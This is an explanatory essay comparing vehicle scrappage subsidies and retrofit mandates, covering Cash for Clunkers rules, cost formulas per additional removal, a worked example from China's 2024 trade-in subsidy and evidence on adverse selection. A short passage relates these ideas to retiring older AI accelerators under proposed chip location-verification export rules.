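# Vehicle scrappage subsidies and diesel retrofit mandates, and what they suggest about retiring old AI accelerators

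## Two ways to deal with old machines already in use

Governments have two broad ways to deal with polluting vehicles already on the road. They can pay owners to hand in old vehicles for destruction, which is called a scrappage programme, or they can order owners to fit cleaner equipment or stop using the vehicle by a set date. Several American states have paid for old cars since the 1990s. During the financial crisis of 2007–2008, most of the large car-producing countries started national scrappage programmes to support their car makers. *Green vehicle replacement programs as a response to the COVID-19 crisis* (Bieker and Mock, 2020) reviews these programmes country by country. The best known among English speakers is the United States' Car Allowance Rebate System, usually called Cash for Clunkers, which ran in July and August 2009.

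Governments need such measures because vehicle standards normally apply only to new vehicles. When a regulator sets an emission limit starting with a given model year, vehicles sold earlier stay legal under the limit for their own year. The fleet (all vehicles sold and still usable) therefore changes only as fast as owners scrap and replace old vehicles. If every vehicle lasted twenty years and sales were steady, a new standard would take ten years to reach half the fleet.

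Real fleets also turn over slowly. NHTSA's *Consumer Assistance to Recycle and Save Act of 2009* (2009), the report to Congress by the highway safety agency that ran Cash for Clunkers, gives an average age of 14 years for the vehicles handed in. The agency estimated that the cars would have lasted another 9 years and the light trucks another 10. A typical trade-in dated from about 1995 and would have run until about 2018 under rules from the mid-1990s. The emission controls on an old vehicle are also less likely to be working properly.

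### Paying owners

A scrappage subsidy is a public payment to an owner who hands in an old vehicle for destruction. Most of the large national schemes paid only owners who also bought a replacement. GAO's *Auto Industry* (2010), a review by the audit office of the United States Congress, describes several programmes without that condition, in which the government bought the old vehicle and the owner was free to decide whether to replace it. California paid $1,000 to owners whose cars had failed the state's smog check. Canada paid C$300 for cars of model year 1995 or older, and some provinces offered vouchers for public transport or a bicycle instead.

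The trade-in requirement strongly affects who can take part. The average new vehicle bought under Cash for Clunkers cost $22,592 (figure cited in Gayer and Parker, *Cash for Clunkers*, 2013), so a buyer with a $4,500 credit still had to pay most of the price. The economist Alan Blinder, whose July 2008 newspaper article first drew wide attention to the idea in the United States, had proposed a means test, but Congress left it out. Texas restricted its own programme to low-income households, which received $3,000 to $3,500 towards a replacement costing no more than $25,000.

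China currently uses both forms. Pei (2025), in *China's expanded incentives for scrapping and replacing transportation equipment in 2025*, explains that truck owners can collect a subsidy for scrapping alone and a further one if they buy a cleaner truck, while car owners get nothing unless they buy a replacement. Car owners can also claim a smaller trade-in subsidy for selling their old car and buying a new one. This doesn't require scrapping, so the old car stays in use.

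Taxpayers pay most of the cost of a subsidy, though manufacturers have sometimes shared it. In Britain, the government paid £1,000 per vehicle and the manufacturer paid another £1,000. In one of Spain's two schemes, the manufacturer contributed €1,000 towards a new car, twice as much as the national government.

### Ordering owners

A retrofit mandate is a legal duty to fit new equipment to a machine already in use. On diesel vehicles this is usually a particulate filter, which traps soot in the exhaust. The owner pays for the filter and keeps the vehicle. A phase-out date is harsher because it bans all use of the machine after that date, whatever its condition, and the owner loses its remaining years of service. The owner bears the cost first in both cases, though truck operators may recover part of it through higher freight rates, and a government may reduce it with grants.

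An order and a payment can work together, as Chinese truck policy shows. Owners there must retire their trucks at 15 years of age, and they get a larger subsidy for scrapping them earlier. According to Pei, the owner of a heavy-duty diesel truck receives ¥45,000 for scrapping it four or more years before the deadline, ¥35,000 for two to four years, ¥12,000 for one to two, and nothing in the last year. The state is paying for the extra time off the road, so it offers nothing when the law will soon remove the truck anyway.

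The two approaches also differ in how many vehicles they cover. A subsidy covers only the vehicles that its budget can pay for and whose owners choose to take part. Cash for Clunkers cost nearly $3 billion and took in less than 1 percent of the vehicles on American roads. An order covers every vehicle in its class at little cost to the government, provided the authorities can find the owners who ignore it.

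### The main programmes

The table lists seven programmes. The American figures come from NHTSA, the French and British ones from Bieker and Mock, and the Chinese ones from Pei. The Bay Area figures come from GAO, as do the age limit and dates of the German scheme. The other German figures come from Bieker and Mock.

| Programme | Dates | Eligible vehicles | Payment or duty | Vehicles | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
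| Cash for Clunkers (United States) | July–August 2009 | Under 25 years old, generally 18 miles per gallon or less | $3,500 or $4,500 towards a new vehicle | 677,842 | $3 billion, of which $2.85 billion went on credits |
| Umweltprämie (Germany) | January–September 2009 | Cars 9 years or older | €2,500 towards a new or nearly new car | 1.93 million | €5 billion |
| Prime à la casse (France) | Crisis version from December 2008, cut back in 2010 | Cars and vans over 10 years old | €1,000 towards a new vehicle; cars had to emit under 160 g of CO2 per km | About 600,000 in 2009 | €600 million |
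| British scheme of 2009 | May 2009–March 2010 | Cars over 10 years old, vans over 8 | £1,000 from the state and £1,000 from the manufacturer towards a new vehicle | 400,000 | £400 million of public money |
| China's trade-in subsidy | Since 2024 | In 2025: petrol cars registered by June 2012, diesel cars by June 2014, electric and other "new energy" cars by the end of 2018; diesel trucks up to the China IV standard | Cars: ¥15,000 or ¥20,000 towards a new one. Trucks: ¥10,000–45,000 for scrapping, ¥25,000–95,000 more for replacing | Target: by 2027, twice as many cars scrapped as in 2023 | ¥300 billion in 2024 and ¥500 billion planned for 2025, for all kinds of goods and equipment |
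| Bay Area buyback (California) | Since June 1996 | Model year 1989 or older (rule in 2010) | $1,000, no replacement required | At most about 6,500 a year (budget divided by payment) | $6.5 million in 2009 |
| Truck and Bus Regulation (California) | Adopted 2008, last main deadline 2023 | Heavy diesel trucks and buses | Duty to fit filters or move to newer engines by set dates | All vehicles in the class | No subsidy in the rule itself; owners pay |

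The vehicle counts for the subsidies measure payments made or purchases supported. They can include many vehicles that would have gone out of use anyway, so the number removed because of the programme can be much lower.

### The rules of Cash for Clunkers

Cash for Clunkers is the most closely studied of these schemes, and interpreting almost any estimate of its effects requires knowing its rules. Congress wrote most of the rules into the Consumer Assistance to Recycle and Save Act, which President Obama signed on 24 June 2009, and NHTSA had thirty days to supply the rest.

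The old vehicle had to be drivable and less than 25 years old. Its owner had to have kept it continuously registered and insured for the previous year, which excluded cars already sitting idle without registration or insurance. Its official combined city and highway fuel economy could be no more than 18 miles per gallon. The government does not rate the largest pickups and vans for fuel economy, so those had to be from model year 2001 or earlier instead.

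The replacement had to be a new vehicle with a base list price of no more than $45,000, and the customer had to buy it or lease it for at least five years.

The gain in fuel economy decided the size of the credit. A new passenger car needed a rating of at least 22 miles per gallon. It earned $3,500 if it beat the old vehicle by 4 to 9 miles per gallon and $4,500 if it beat it by 10 or more. Heavier vehicles faced easier tests:

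- Sport utility vehicles and small or medium pickups and vans needed 18 miles per gallon. A gain of 2 earned the lower credit and a gain of 5 the higher.
- Large pickups and vans needed 15 miles per gallon. If the trade-in was of the same class, a gain of 1 earned the lower credit and a gain of 2 the higher.
- The very largest work trucks could earn only $3,500, in exchange for another of equal or lower weight rating, and such trucks could absorb no more than 7.5 percent of the money.

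As a result, the same credit could buy quite different fuel savings. An owner who replaced a 14-mile-per-gallon van with a 16-mile-per-gallon one got $4,500 and saved about 89 gallons over 10,000 miles. An owner who went from 18 to 28 miles per gallon in a passenger car got the same credit and saved about 198 gallons.

Each person could use the scheme once. The dealer took the credit off the price, disabled the old engine and sent the vehicle to be crushed or shredded. The dealer also had to estimate the trade-in's scrap value and add all but $50 of it to the customer's credit. Gayer and Parker report that non-compliance with this rule was widespread, with many dealers putting the scrap value at exactly $50 and so adding nothing.

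The agency had expected about 3,000 claims a day but received an average of 22,400 a day over the first ten days. Dealers could start submitting claims on 27 July, and the original $1 billion was gone by 30 July. Congress added $2 billion on 7 August, and the agency closed the programme to new transactions on 24 August, about eight weeks after the first eligible purchase date of 1 July. The agency paid 677,842 credits, averaging $4,209 each.

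### Three aims and three measures of success

Whether that was a success depends on what the money was for. GAO found that Congress and the administration had stated two broad aims, to stimulate the economy and to put more fuel-efficient vehicles on the road, with safety as a supplementary benefit. These aims overlap less than the official statements suggest, and each needs a different measure of success.

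The right measure of a sales stimulus is the number of additional purchases, meaning replacements bought within a stated period that nobody would otherwise have bought in that period. The choice of period matters because, in a slump, a government may be content to move a sale from next spring to this summer, even if the two-year total stays the same. Estimates of the additional sales under Cash for Clunkers range from 125,000 to about 598,000, partly because analysts treated these shifted purchases differently.

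A stimulus does not require scrappage. Japan's 2009–2010 scheme supported about 2.8 million purchases, and Bieker and Mock report that only 730,000 of them involved giving up an old vehicle. If the aim is stimulus, destroying working cars is a drawback. Gayer and Parker note that it reduces the country's capital stock, a loss their figures for output and jobs leave out.

If the goal is cleaner air, the emphasis is nearly the opposite: the benefit is the pollution the old vehicle would have emitted over the rest of its life, minus what its replacement emits. Scrapping a rarely driven car stimulates sales as much as scrapping any other, but does almost nothing for air quality. Selling a new car is not a benefit in itself, and making it also causes emissions. Bieker and Mock reason that if a programme only brings a replacement forward, the production emissions and the avoided driving emissions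 should both be counted in proportion to the time shifted. They also warn that a premium that raises total sales without removing old vehicles can enlarge the fleet and increase greenhouse gas emissions.

"Cleaner air" covers two targets. Carbon dioxide emissions depend on how much fuel a vehicle burns, and a catalytic converter doesn't reduce them, whereas emissions of soot and smog-forming gases depend heavily on the age and condition of the emission controls. A climate programme would therefore select vehicles by fuel economy, and a smog programme by age or a tailpipe test. Of the programmes in GAO's comparison, only Cash for Clunkers used fuel economy. The others used age, a failed emissions test or, in one Californian case, roadside sensors that identified gross polluters. Germany's scheme was officially called an "environmental premium", but its only requirement for the new car was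 the Euro 4 standard, which new cars already had to meet.

Safety benefits are measured in deaths and injuries avoided, and there is little evidence on these. NHTSA noted that most 14-year-old vehicles lacked electronic stability control, side air bags and other recent equipment. But many participants traded a large vehicle for a smaller one, whose occupants tend to be more vulnerable in certain crashes, though some of the sport utility vehicles they gave up were more prone to roll over. The agency did not expect the programme to change the overall cost of crashes significantly.

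How long the programmes lasted reflected their aims. In GAO's comparison, only the American and German schemes were meant to stimulate the economy, and they ran for about two and eight months respectively. Several of the programmes aimed at local air quality had already been running for more than ten years.

### Why the question arises for AI chips

A similar gap between new and old machines is emerging among AI accelerators, the chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, that companies use to train and run AI models. American legislators who want to keep these chips out of China have proposed requiring location verification, a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required this before anyone exported a chip, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. An amendment before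 the House Rules Committee (2026) keeps those conditions and gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to impose the requirement. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. A chip installed before the rule takes effect and never moved again would be exempt, much as a 1995 pickup is exempt from the 2009 standards. There is disagreement about how much of the necessary technology those older chips lack. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports the objection that major changes to chip architecture take two to three years. It also reports the opposing view of James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, that Nvidia's own documentation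 shows the necessary encryption key is already in place. If Petrie is right, a retrofit order might be feasible for some installed chips. For chips without such a key, the remaining options would be to buy them back, set an end date for their use or leave them in use.

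## What it costs to remove one vehicle

In July 2026 Ireland offered €5,000 towards a new electric car to anyone who scrapped a petrol or diesel car more than 13 years old. Gov.ie's *ICE2EV Pilot Scheme indicates strong consumer demand for transition to EVs* gives a budget of €10 million for 2,000 cars. Buyers also received an existing €3,500 grant, which private buyers of electric cars can claim without scrapping anything, so each buyer received €8,500 in public money. Before the scheme opened, The Irish Times' *New EV scrappage scheme for used cars ‘already oversubscribed’* (2026) reported a figure of 1,177 cars, which is what €10 million would cover at €8,500 each, but the €3,500 grant turned out to be funded separately.

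The payment per car is therefore easy to work out, but the cost of removing a car is harder, because it depends on how many owners would have scrapped theirs without the subsidy. *The scrappage scheme* (Comyn, 2026) cites sales data showing that Irish owners traded in about 30,000 cars aged 13 or older in 2025, when there was no scheme. If all 2,000 places had gone to people who were about to scrap their cars anyway, the €10 million would have removed no extra cars.

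### From the payment to the harm avoided

Calculating a useful measure of cost from the payment takes several steps. Let *s* be the payment per vehicle plus the cost per vehicle of running the scheme. The European Conference of Ministers of Transport reviewed the schemes of the 1990s in *Improving the Environmental Performance of Vehicles* (1999), which puts administration at $50–100 per car in the American and Canadian programmes. Most of the American programmes paid owners $500–600, so administration can add a sizeable amount.

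Let *a* be the additional share, the fraction of vehicles the government pays for that would have stayed in use without the programme. The cost per additional removal is *s* ÷ *a*. If half the removals are additional, the government pays for two vehicles for every additional one removed.

Let *L* be the number of years that a vehicle removed because of the program would otherwise have stayed in use. The cost per year of use avoided is *s* ÷ (*a* × *L*).

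Finally, let *h* be the harm avoided per year of use. ECMT calculates it as the old vehicle's emissions per kilometre times its yearly distance, minus the same product for whatever replaces it. Some of the avoided use may reappear because a supposedly scrapped vehicle keeps running or moves somewhere else. If *λ* is the share lost to this leakage, the full formula is:

cost per unit of harm avoided = *s* ÷ (*a* × *L* × *h* × (1 − *λ*))

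The denominator is a product, so a scheme that scores close to zero on one term has a high cost per vehicle removed, even if it scores well on the others.

ECMT's version of the formula has no *a* because it uses the average remaining life of all the vehicles scrapped, including those that were on their way to the scrapyard anyway and so contribute roughly zero. That average already equals *a* × *L*, so dividing it by the additional share as well counts the same wasted payments twice.

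### A worked example from China

*China's Vehicle Trade-In Subsidy* (Dua, 2025) provides most of the numbers needed to calculate this cost for one large scheme. Dua, a researcher at the Saudi energy institute KAPSARC, surveyed 1,223 people who had used China's 2024 car subsidy. The subsidy paid ¥20,000 towards a battery-electric car or plug-in hybrid and ¥15,000 towards a petrol car, an average of about $2,400. Dua asked participants whether they would have traded in their old car for a new one in 2024 without the subsidy, and how much longer they would otherwise have kept the old one.

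About 44 percent would not have made the trade that year. Dividing $2,400 by 0.44 gives Dua's figure of roughly $5,400 per additional trade-in.

Participants replaced their cars an average of 1.2 years early. That average covers everyone in the survey, so it already equals *a* × *L*, and the cost per year of old-vehicle use avoided is $2,400 ÷ 1.2, or about $2,000. Dividing $5,400 by 1.2 would double-count, giving $4,500. If the people who would have traded in 2024 anyway hardly changed their timing, the other 44 percent must have given up their cars about 2.7 years early.

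For *h*, the old cars averaged 8.8 kilometres per litre and the new ones the equivalent of 24.9. The median participant drove 10,000–15,000 kilometres a year, and at the midpoint of 12,500 the switch saves about 920 litres a year. The table combines the steps. The leakage rate in its last row is only illustrative, because Dua does not estimate one.

| Step | Formula | China, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per vehicle | *s* | $2,400 |
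| Cost per additional trade-in | *s* ÷ *a* | $5,400 |
| Cost per year of use avoided | *s* ÷ (*a* × *L*) | $2,000 |
| Cost per litre of fuel avoided | *s* ÷ (*a* × *L* × *h*) | $2.20 |
| The same, if 10 percent leaks | *s* ÷ (*a* × *L* × *h* × 0.9) | $2.40 |

Dua adds up the fuel savings respondent by respondent and gets about $2 per litre, so the shortcut with averages comes close.

Results differed greatly by income. Participants with below-median incomes replaced their cars about 1.9 years early, compared with about 0.5 years for those above the median. If both groups received the average payment, a year of avoided use cost about $1,300 in the first group and $4,800 in the second. The additional share was 59 percent among buyers of electric cars and plug-in hybrids, about twice that of petrol buyers. An additional trade-in therefore cost less among the electric and plug-in buyers ($4,600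 against $6,800), even though their payment was larger. This doesn't show that the larger payment caused the better result, because people chose which kind of car to buy.

All of these figures depend on people's accounts of what they would have done without the subsidy. Dua acknowledges this, and also notes that the study does not separate the effect of the national subsidy from the effects of local incentives or changes in the wider economy. Respondents who like the subsidy may exaggerate its influence, while those who had only vaguely meant to buy a car may remember a firm plan and understate it.

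Studies of behaviour avoid this problem. In *Cash for Corollas*, Hoekstra, Puller and West (2016) compared households on either side of the eligibility cut-off for Cash for Clunkers. They found that more than half of the subsidies went to households that would have bought a new vehicle during the same two months anyway. Dua cites an earlier estimate by Li, Linn and Spiller (2013) that about 55 percent of the purchases were additional. The Chinese figure of 44 percent is therefore plausible for a scheme of this type, but the American estimates are weak support for it because they cover a different country in a recession and use different time windows.

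### Extra purchases and extra removals

These studies mostly measure additional purchases, and the number of additional removals can be very different. Suppose a woman was going to buy a new car this month and sell her old one to a neighbour, who would have driven it for six more years. A scrappage subsidy takes the old car off the road without changing her purchase. Suppose instead that a man's car is about to fail for good and he plans to replace it with a used one. If the subsidy persuades him to buy new, it adds a new-car purchase but no removal, because his old car would have been scrapped anyway.

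The cost of removing a vehicle under Cash for Clunkers depends on what would otherwise have happened to it. Hoekstra and colleagues found that some purchases would have happened during the programme's two months anyway, and that it brought the rest forward by eight months at most. If every old vehicle would have been scrapped when its owner replaced it, the programme avoided less than four months of use per vehicle on average. At the average credit of $4,209, that is more than $12,600 per year of use avoided. If every one would instead have been resold and lasted the nine more years that NHTSA estimated for cars, the cost was about $470 per year. The real cost lies between these two figures, but studies of new-car sales cannot determine where.

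The same uncertainty affects the Chinese figures. Some of the 56 percent who would have traded in their cars anyway might have passed them on to other drivers. The 1.2 years is only how much longer the owner would have kept the car, and another owner might have driven it after that. So the scheme may have prevented more use of old cars than Dua's figures show.

Counts of scrapped cars get closer to the right quantity, which is the number scrapped because of the subsidy. Owners scrapped 1.56 million vehicles under France's two schemes of 1994–1996. ECMT cites an estimate by the French car makers' association that about 700,000 of these, or 45 percent, were additional. In Italy, owners scrapped roughly 4 percent of the fleet under the scheme of 1997. The share of cars leaving the fleet rose from 3.7 percent a year in the previous four years to 6.6 percent that year. The increase of 2.9 percentage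 points is about 70 percent of the number scrapped under the scheme. That probably overstates the scheme's effect, because the previous four years were a slump and Italian car sales were already recovering before the scheme began.

The length of the period measured also matters. In Spain, owners scrapped and replaced 211,000 vehicles under the scheme in 1994, and researchers estimated that 199,000 of those replacements were additional. Owners scrapped and replaced another 146,000 in 1995, but the estimated net effect that year was minus 23,000 because some owners had already replaced their vehicles early. The estimated share of replacements that were additional fell from 94 percent in the first year to 49 percent over the two years combined.

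To find out how much sooner a particular scheme retires cars, someone would have to find out what happens to similar old cars that don't get the subsidy. Access Magazine's *Scrapping Old Cars* notes that the claimed benefits assume the vehicle would otherwise have been driven for some time, and asks how early the programme really retired it. Entry rules only partly answer that question. According to Anglo Celt's *EV scrappage boost* (2026), an Irish applicant had to have owned the old car for at least a year, with current tax and insurance and a roadworthiness test that was valid or had expired within the previous six months. These rules exclude wrecks, but a car that meets them all could still have been scrapped within a month without the subsidy.

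Ireland could run a good test. The Irish Times reported in *Government shuts EV scrappage scheme for older cars within hours* (2026) that the scheme was oversubscribed before it opened, so there should be owners who wanted the payment and missed it. Officials could follow their cars through registration and inspection records for several years. The share of cars still in use, under any owner, would give an estimate of *a*, and how long the cars lasted would give *L*. Odometer readings would show how far they were driven. The comparison would be imperfect because some owners might keep an old car in the hope of a second scheme.

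For its official review, the transport department plans to look at where participants live, what they scrapped and which electric cars they bought, according to the Irish Times' *People were buying sensible cars, not Teslas* (2026). None of that will show how many of the 2,000 cars would still have been on the road without the subsidy.

### Cost to the budget and cost to society

All the figures so far are for public spending. ECMT considers this the right measure of cost to citizens, who pay the taxes and give up whatever else the money could have bought. It calls a payment for a car that was about to be scrapped anyway a dead-weight loss. But it treats dealers' price cuts during a scheme as redistribution, because the buyer gains what the dealer loses.

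Much the same is true of the wasted subsidy. If an owner would have scrapped the car regardless, the subsidy moves $2,400 from taxpayers to the owner. Society loses only the administrative work and whatever damage the extra taxes do to the economy. ECMT's approach makes sense for a ministry with a fixed budget, but it overstates the cost to the country as a whole.

China's scheme began with payments of ¥7,000 and ¥10,000. The government later at least doubled both and paid the increase retroactively to people who had already traded in their cars. This extra money was an especially clear transfer, because it came too late to influence their decision unless they had expected it.

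Destroying a car that still works is a real loss. *How Targeted Vehicle Scrappage Subsidies Can Reduce Pollution Effectively*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, gives the example of an owner whose car needs $2,000 of repairs. If an identical car in working order costs $1,000, it makes sense to scrap the damaged one, and any subsidy for doing so is purely a transfer to the owner. If the identical car costs $3,000, it makes sense to repair the damaged one, which is worth about $1,000 to its owner. A $2,400 subsidy that persuades this owner to scrap it destroys that $1,000 of value and leaves the owner $1,400 better off.

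An owner will normally refuse a payment smaller than the loss from taking part, so the loss per additional trade-in should fall between zero and the full payment. In the Chinese scheme, every 100 participants cost the budget $240,000, and 44 of them were additional. Assuming the losses of those 44 are spread evenly over that range, they average $1,200 and total about $53,000. Assuming also that raising each dollar of tax does a further 20 cents of damage, that adds $48,000. The cost to society is then roughly $101,000, or $2,300 per additional trade-in, compared with a budget cost of $5,400. It would be higher if some of the other 56 cars could have been resold, because crushing those also destroys value.

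ECMT rejects the claim, sometimes made by supporters of trade-in schemes, that sales tax on the new cars pays back the budget cost. Some buyers would have paid the tax without the scheme, and many of the others just pay it earlier. Households that spend more on a car also spend less on other taxed goods. In Italy, spending on furniture and home maintenance fell during the 1997 scheme.

How cost is measured can change whether a scheme looks worthwhile. The only cost-benefit analysis of a completed scheme that ECMT found, for Norway in 1996, put the benefits at about half the costs. If the analysts counted the whole payment as a cost, excluding the part that was a transfer would make the scheme look considerably better.

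### Why a higher offer costs more than it seems to

A government can get more vehicles scrapped by offering more money, but it usually has to pay the higher price to every owner who accepts. Suppose 10,000 owners would accept $1,000 and a total of 14,000 would accept $1,500. Raising the offer to $1,500 increases the total cost from $10 million to $21 million, so the extra 4,000 vehicles cost $2,750 each, even though each owner receives only $1,500. Of the additional $11 million, $5 million goes to the 10,000 owners who would have accepted $1,000.

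If raising the payment *s* by 1 percent brings in *e* percent more vehicles, one more vehicle costs *s* × (1 + 1/*e*). When *e* is 1, the extra vehicle costs twice the payment.

Choosing a payment therefore requires an estimate of how many owners will accept each price. Hahn (1995), in *An Economic Analysis of Scrappage*, weighed the benefits and costs of such programmes, with a simulation for Los Angeles. According to ECMT, Hahn started from a Delaware pilot that had retired 125 old cars and estimated how many owners would accept different payments. He then calculated the pollution avoided at each payment, assuming that an average car from the existing fleet replaced each scrapped one, and compared the net benefits. The method is sound, but 125 cars are a small sample for predicting what the owners of many thousands would do.

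ECMT expects a small programme to be able to concentrate on the dirtiest cars, while a larger one moves on to newer and better-maintained cars, whose owners want more money and whose removal avoids less pollution. A large programme may also raise the price of old cars in general. *Will Speeding the Retirement of Old Cars Improve Air Quality*, an article in Resources, gives this as one reason for a large programme's higher cost per ton. The article adds that a permanent offer may encourage people to keep an old car just to sell it to the programme.

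A higher offer can be better than the lowest one, because a very low offer appeals mainly to people who were going to scrap their cars anyway. Suppose that was true of 6,000 of the 10,000 owners who accepted $1,000. The programme then paid $2,500 for each of the 4,000 additional removals. At $1,500 it pays $2,625 for each of 8,000, which is twice as many additional removals for only 5 percent more apiece.

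Ireland could probably have filled its 2,000 places with a smaller payment, since they were all taken within 75 minutes. The Irish Times calculates that another 10,000 cars would cost €85 million at the same rates, including the €3,500 grant. That would cover fewer than 2 percent of the more than 733,000 petrol and diesel cars over 13 years old still in use in the country.

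## Which vehicles owners hand in

When a government offers the same sum for every old car, each owner compares it with what the car is worth to keep or sell. The owners who accept are mostly those whose cars are worth little, usually because the car won't last much longer or because they hardly drive it. Economists call this adverse selection. It lowers both the years of use avoided and the harm avoided per year in the cost formula.

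Suppose a government offers $800 for any of these five cars.

| Car | Worth to its owner | Years left | Miles per year | Miles left | Owner accepts $800? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| B | $400 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | Yes |
| C | $700 | 2 | 5,000 | 10,000 | Yes |
| D | $1,200 | 4 | 7,000 | 28,000 | No |
| E | $2,000 | 6 | 9,000 | 54,000 | No |

The government pays $2,400 and prevents 14,000 miles of driving, or $171 per thousand miles. The five cars have 19,200 miles left on average, so an official who treated the three scrapped cars as average would claim to have prevented 57,600 miles, about four times the true figure. Cars D and E, which account for 85 percent of the future driving, stay on the road.

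A car can also be cheap because its owner has neglected it, and a neglected car may pollute more per mile than others of its age, which would make scrapping it more beneficial. The effect of adverse selection therefore has to be measured, and researchers have done this mainly through a few small American programmes.

### How dirty the cars were and how far people drove them

In June 1990 the oil company Unocal began paying $700 for cars of model year 1970 or older in the Los Angeles area. It wanted to show that scrapping old cars was a cheaper way to reduce smog than tightening refinery rules. Ford, the regional air quality agency and others added money, and the programme scrapped 8,376 cars. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Retiring Old Cars* (1992), a study for the United States Congress, reports that the 74 cars tested emitted an average of 16.3 grams of hydrocarbons per mile from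 the tailpipe, about twice what Unocal had projected and 65 times as much as a new car.

Oil & Gas Journal's *Unocal Auto Scrap Project Tops Expectations* (1990) reported the company's claim that it had removed 53 percent more pollution per car than expected. That figure compares the cars with a forecast, so it doesn't show that they were dirtier than other cars of the same age. The forecast may have been too low for all cars of that age. The Office of Technology Assessment had some reason to think so, because measured emissions from cars in use tended to be higher than the federal emissions model predicted.

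The owners said they had driven the cars about 5,500 miles a year. Unocal compared this with 15,000 for a new car, but the useful comparison is with other old cars. Dill's *Older Vehicles and Air Pollution* cites odometer readings from Unocal's second programme, which showed that the scrapped cars' mileage was 12–26 percent below the average for their model years.

Jennifer Dill, a transport researcher, also surveyed more than 1,200 people who had sold cars to the Bay Area buyback, which then paid $500. She reported in Access Magazine that they too had driven less than the California average. The programme appealed most to households with incomes of $30,000 or less, so rich households unloading spare cars don't explain the low mileage. Dill argues that the people who drive old cars the most can't afford to give them up. In a 1995 national survey, more than 40 percent of the poorest households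 with a pre-1981 vehicle had no other vehicle, and $500 was unlikely to buy another reliable one. Nearly half of the Bay Area sellers switched to a vehicle they already had.

A study of the Delaware pilot that Hahn used found no such gap. Owners who sold their cars reported driving at least as far as owners who refused the offer. But the pilot was small, and almost half the cars had failed emissions tests. The Californian odometer readings are stronger evidence because they don't depend on people's memories. In the 1995 survey, owners of 1970s vehicles overestimated their yearly mileage by 11 percent. Adverse selection by mileage is therefore probably real but moderate, with a gap of about a quarter at most in Unocal's second programme.

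### How long the cars would have lasted

The difference in remaining life is larger, and the Delaware study is the best source on it. In 1992 the electricity producer U.S. Generating Company needed to offset the pollution from transporting coal to one of its plants and calculated that scrapping 125 old cars would be enough. It offered $500 per car to the owners of 1,034 cars with emissions waivers, which let a car stay on the road even if it fails its test again after repairs. Only 60 accepted. The company then approached about 3,000 randomly chosen owners of pre-1980 cars and bought another 65.

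Researchers surveyed owners who sold their cars and a sample of those who refused. They asked about the car's condition, how much longer the owner planned to keep it and the lowest price the owner would have taken. In *Estimating an Emissions Supply Function from Accelerated Vehicle Retirement Programs*, Alberini, Harrington and McConnell (1996) used the answers to estimate how a car's remaining life rises with that lowest price, so they could predict how much pollution each offer would avoid.

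According to an article in Resources, a car sold for $500 would have lasted another 1.7 years on average. The typical pre-1980 car had 4.2 years left, so a planner who used the fleet average would have overstated the benefit by a factor of about 2.5.

A higher offer brings in cars with more life left. The team estimated that at $700, the average car would have had 2.1 years left, and about 13 percent of owners would have accepted, compared with 4.3 percent at the lower offer. But the price rises faster than the remaining life, so each year of use avoided costs $333 instead of $294. The government would pay 13 percent more per year of use avoided and get about three times as many cars.

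The Bay Area sellers were more optimistic about their cars. They thought these would have lasted about three more years, and Dill asked what they would have done without the programme:

- 40 percent would have tried to sell the car.
- 28 percent would have kept it, about half of them after repairs.
- 20 percent would have donated it to charity.
- 6.5 percent would have given it away.
- 5 percent would have junked it.

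In *Travel Behavior and Older Vehicles*, Dill (2001) concludes that about three-quarters of the cars might have stayed on the road for another three years, the remaining life that California's air regulator recommended assuming for every car. If the rest would have been scrapped at once, the average is about two and a quarter years. Some of the sellers might also have failed to find a buyer. Dill still rejects the criticism that most of these cars were about to be scrapped anyway, though they were in worse condition and worth less than other old cars.

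Convenience mattered to sellers as well as price. More than half believed they could have got more than $500 through a newspaper advertisement, and the median estimate was $600. Over a third said the programme was an easy way to sell a car. One man explained that his wife didn't like having strangers come to the house. Convenience brings in some cars worth more than the offer, so the selection is a little less adverse than in the five-car example.

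### What inspection records show

The Delaware and Bay Area lifetimes both depend on owners' forecasts. Sandler (2012), in *Clunkers or Junkers?*, instead used California's database of required regular smog checks from 1998 to 2010. He built usage histories for cars that a long-running local programme had bought, and compared them with similar cars that had not been retired early.

Sandler found adverse selection throughout the programme's life. He also found that its cost-effectiveness fell steadily, which he attributes to the depreciation of the vehicle fleet. For example, if a programme has a fixed model-year limit, the cars it buys are older each year and have less driving left in them.

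Moving the model-year limit forward helps only if the limit advances as fast as cars age. In 2010 the Bay Area programme accepted cars of model year 1989 or older, so the youngest was about 21 years old. The Bay Area Air Quality Management District, the regional agency that runs the programme, now pays $2,000 for a working vehicle of model year 2000 or older, which makes the youngest eligible car about 26 years old.

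Following matched cars is a better method than asking owners to guess, but it can't capture everything an owner knows. An owner whose gearbox is failing has a good reason to sell, and a smog check won't reveal the fault. The matched car may have a sound gearbox and run for years, and the comparison would then overstate what the programme achieved.

Adverse selection does the most damage when the buyer has no reason to avoid it. Fine, a reporter for the Los Angeles Business Journal, describes a scheme in which refineries and other large polluters bought pre-1982 cars for $500 to $700 and scrapped them in return for credits that spared them millions of dollars' worth of pollution controls. California's air regulator recommended calculating such credits by assuming average mileage and three years of remaining life. Under this formula, a company earns as much credit for a car with a month left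 as for one with five years left, and the car with a month left is easier to buy. The scheme drew criticism after one of the chief inspectors publicly made allegations about some of the cars.

### Keeping out cars that are already finished

The simplest remedy is to demand proof that the car is in use. Unocal required owners to drive the car to the scrapyard and show they had owned it for six months. The car had to have been registered for the previous year, and each owner could sell only one. These conditions also kept out middlemen who might have collected wrecks to sell to the programme.

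The Bay Area Air Quality Management District's more detailed 2008 rules allowed a registration gap of up to 180 days during the previous two years, provided that the owner had paid the late fees and the car had been registered for at least the 90 days before the sale. Anyone who had sold a car to the programme in the past twelve months could sell it another only if they had owned that car and kept it continuously registered for two years.

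As under the Irish entry rules, a car that runs but has only a year left, such as car B in the example, can still pass.

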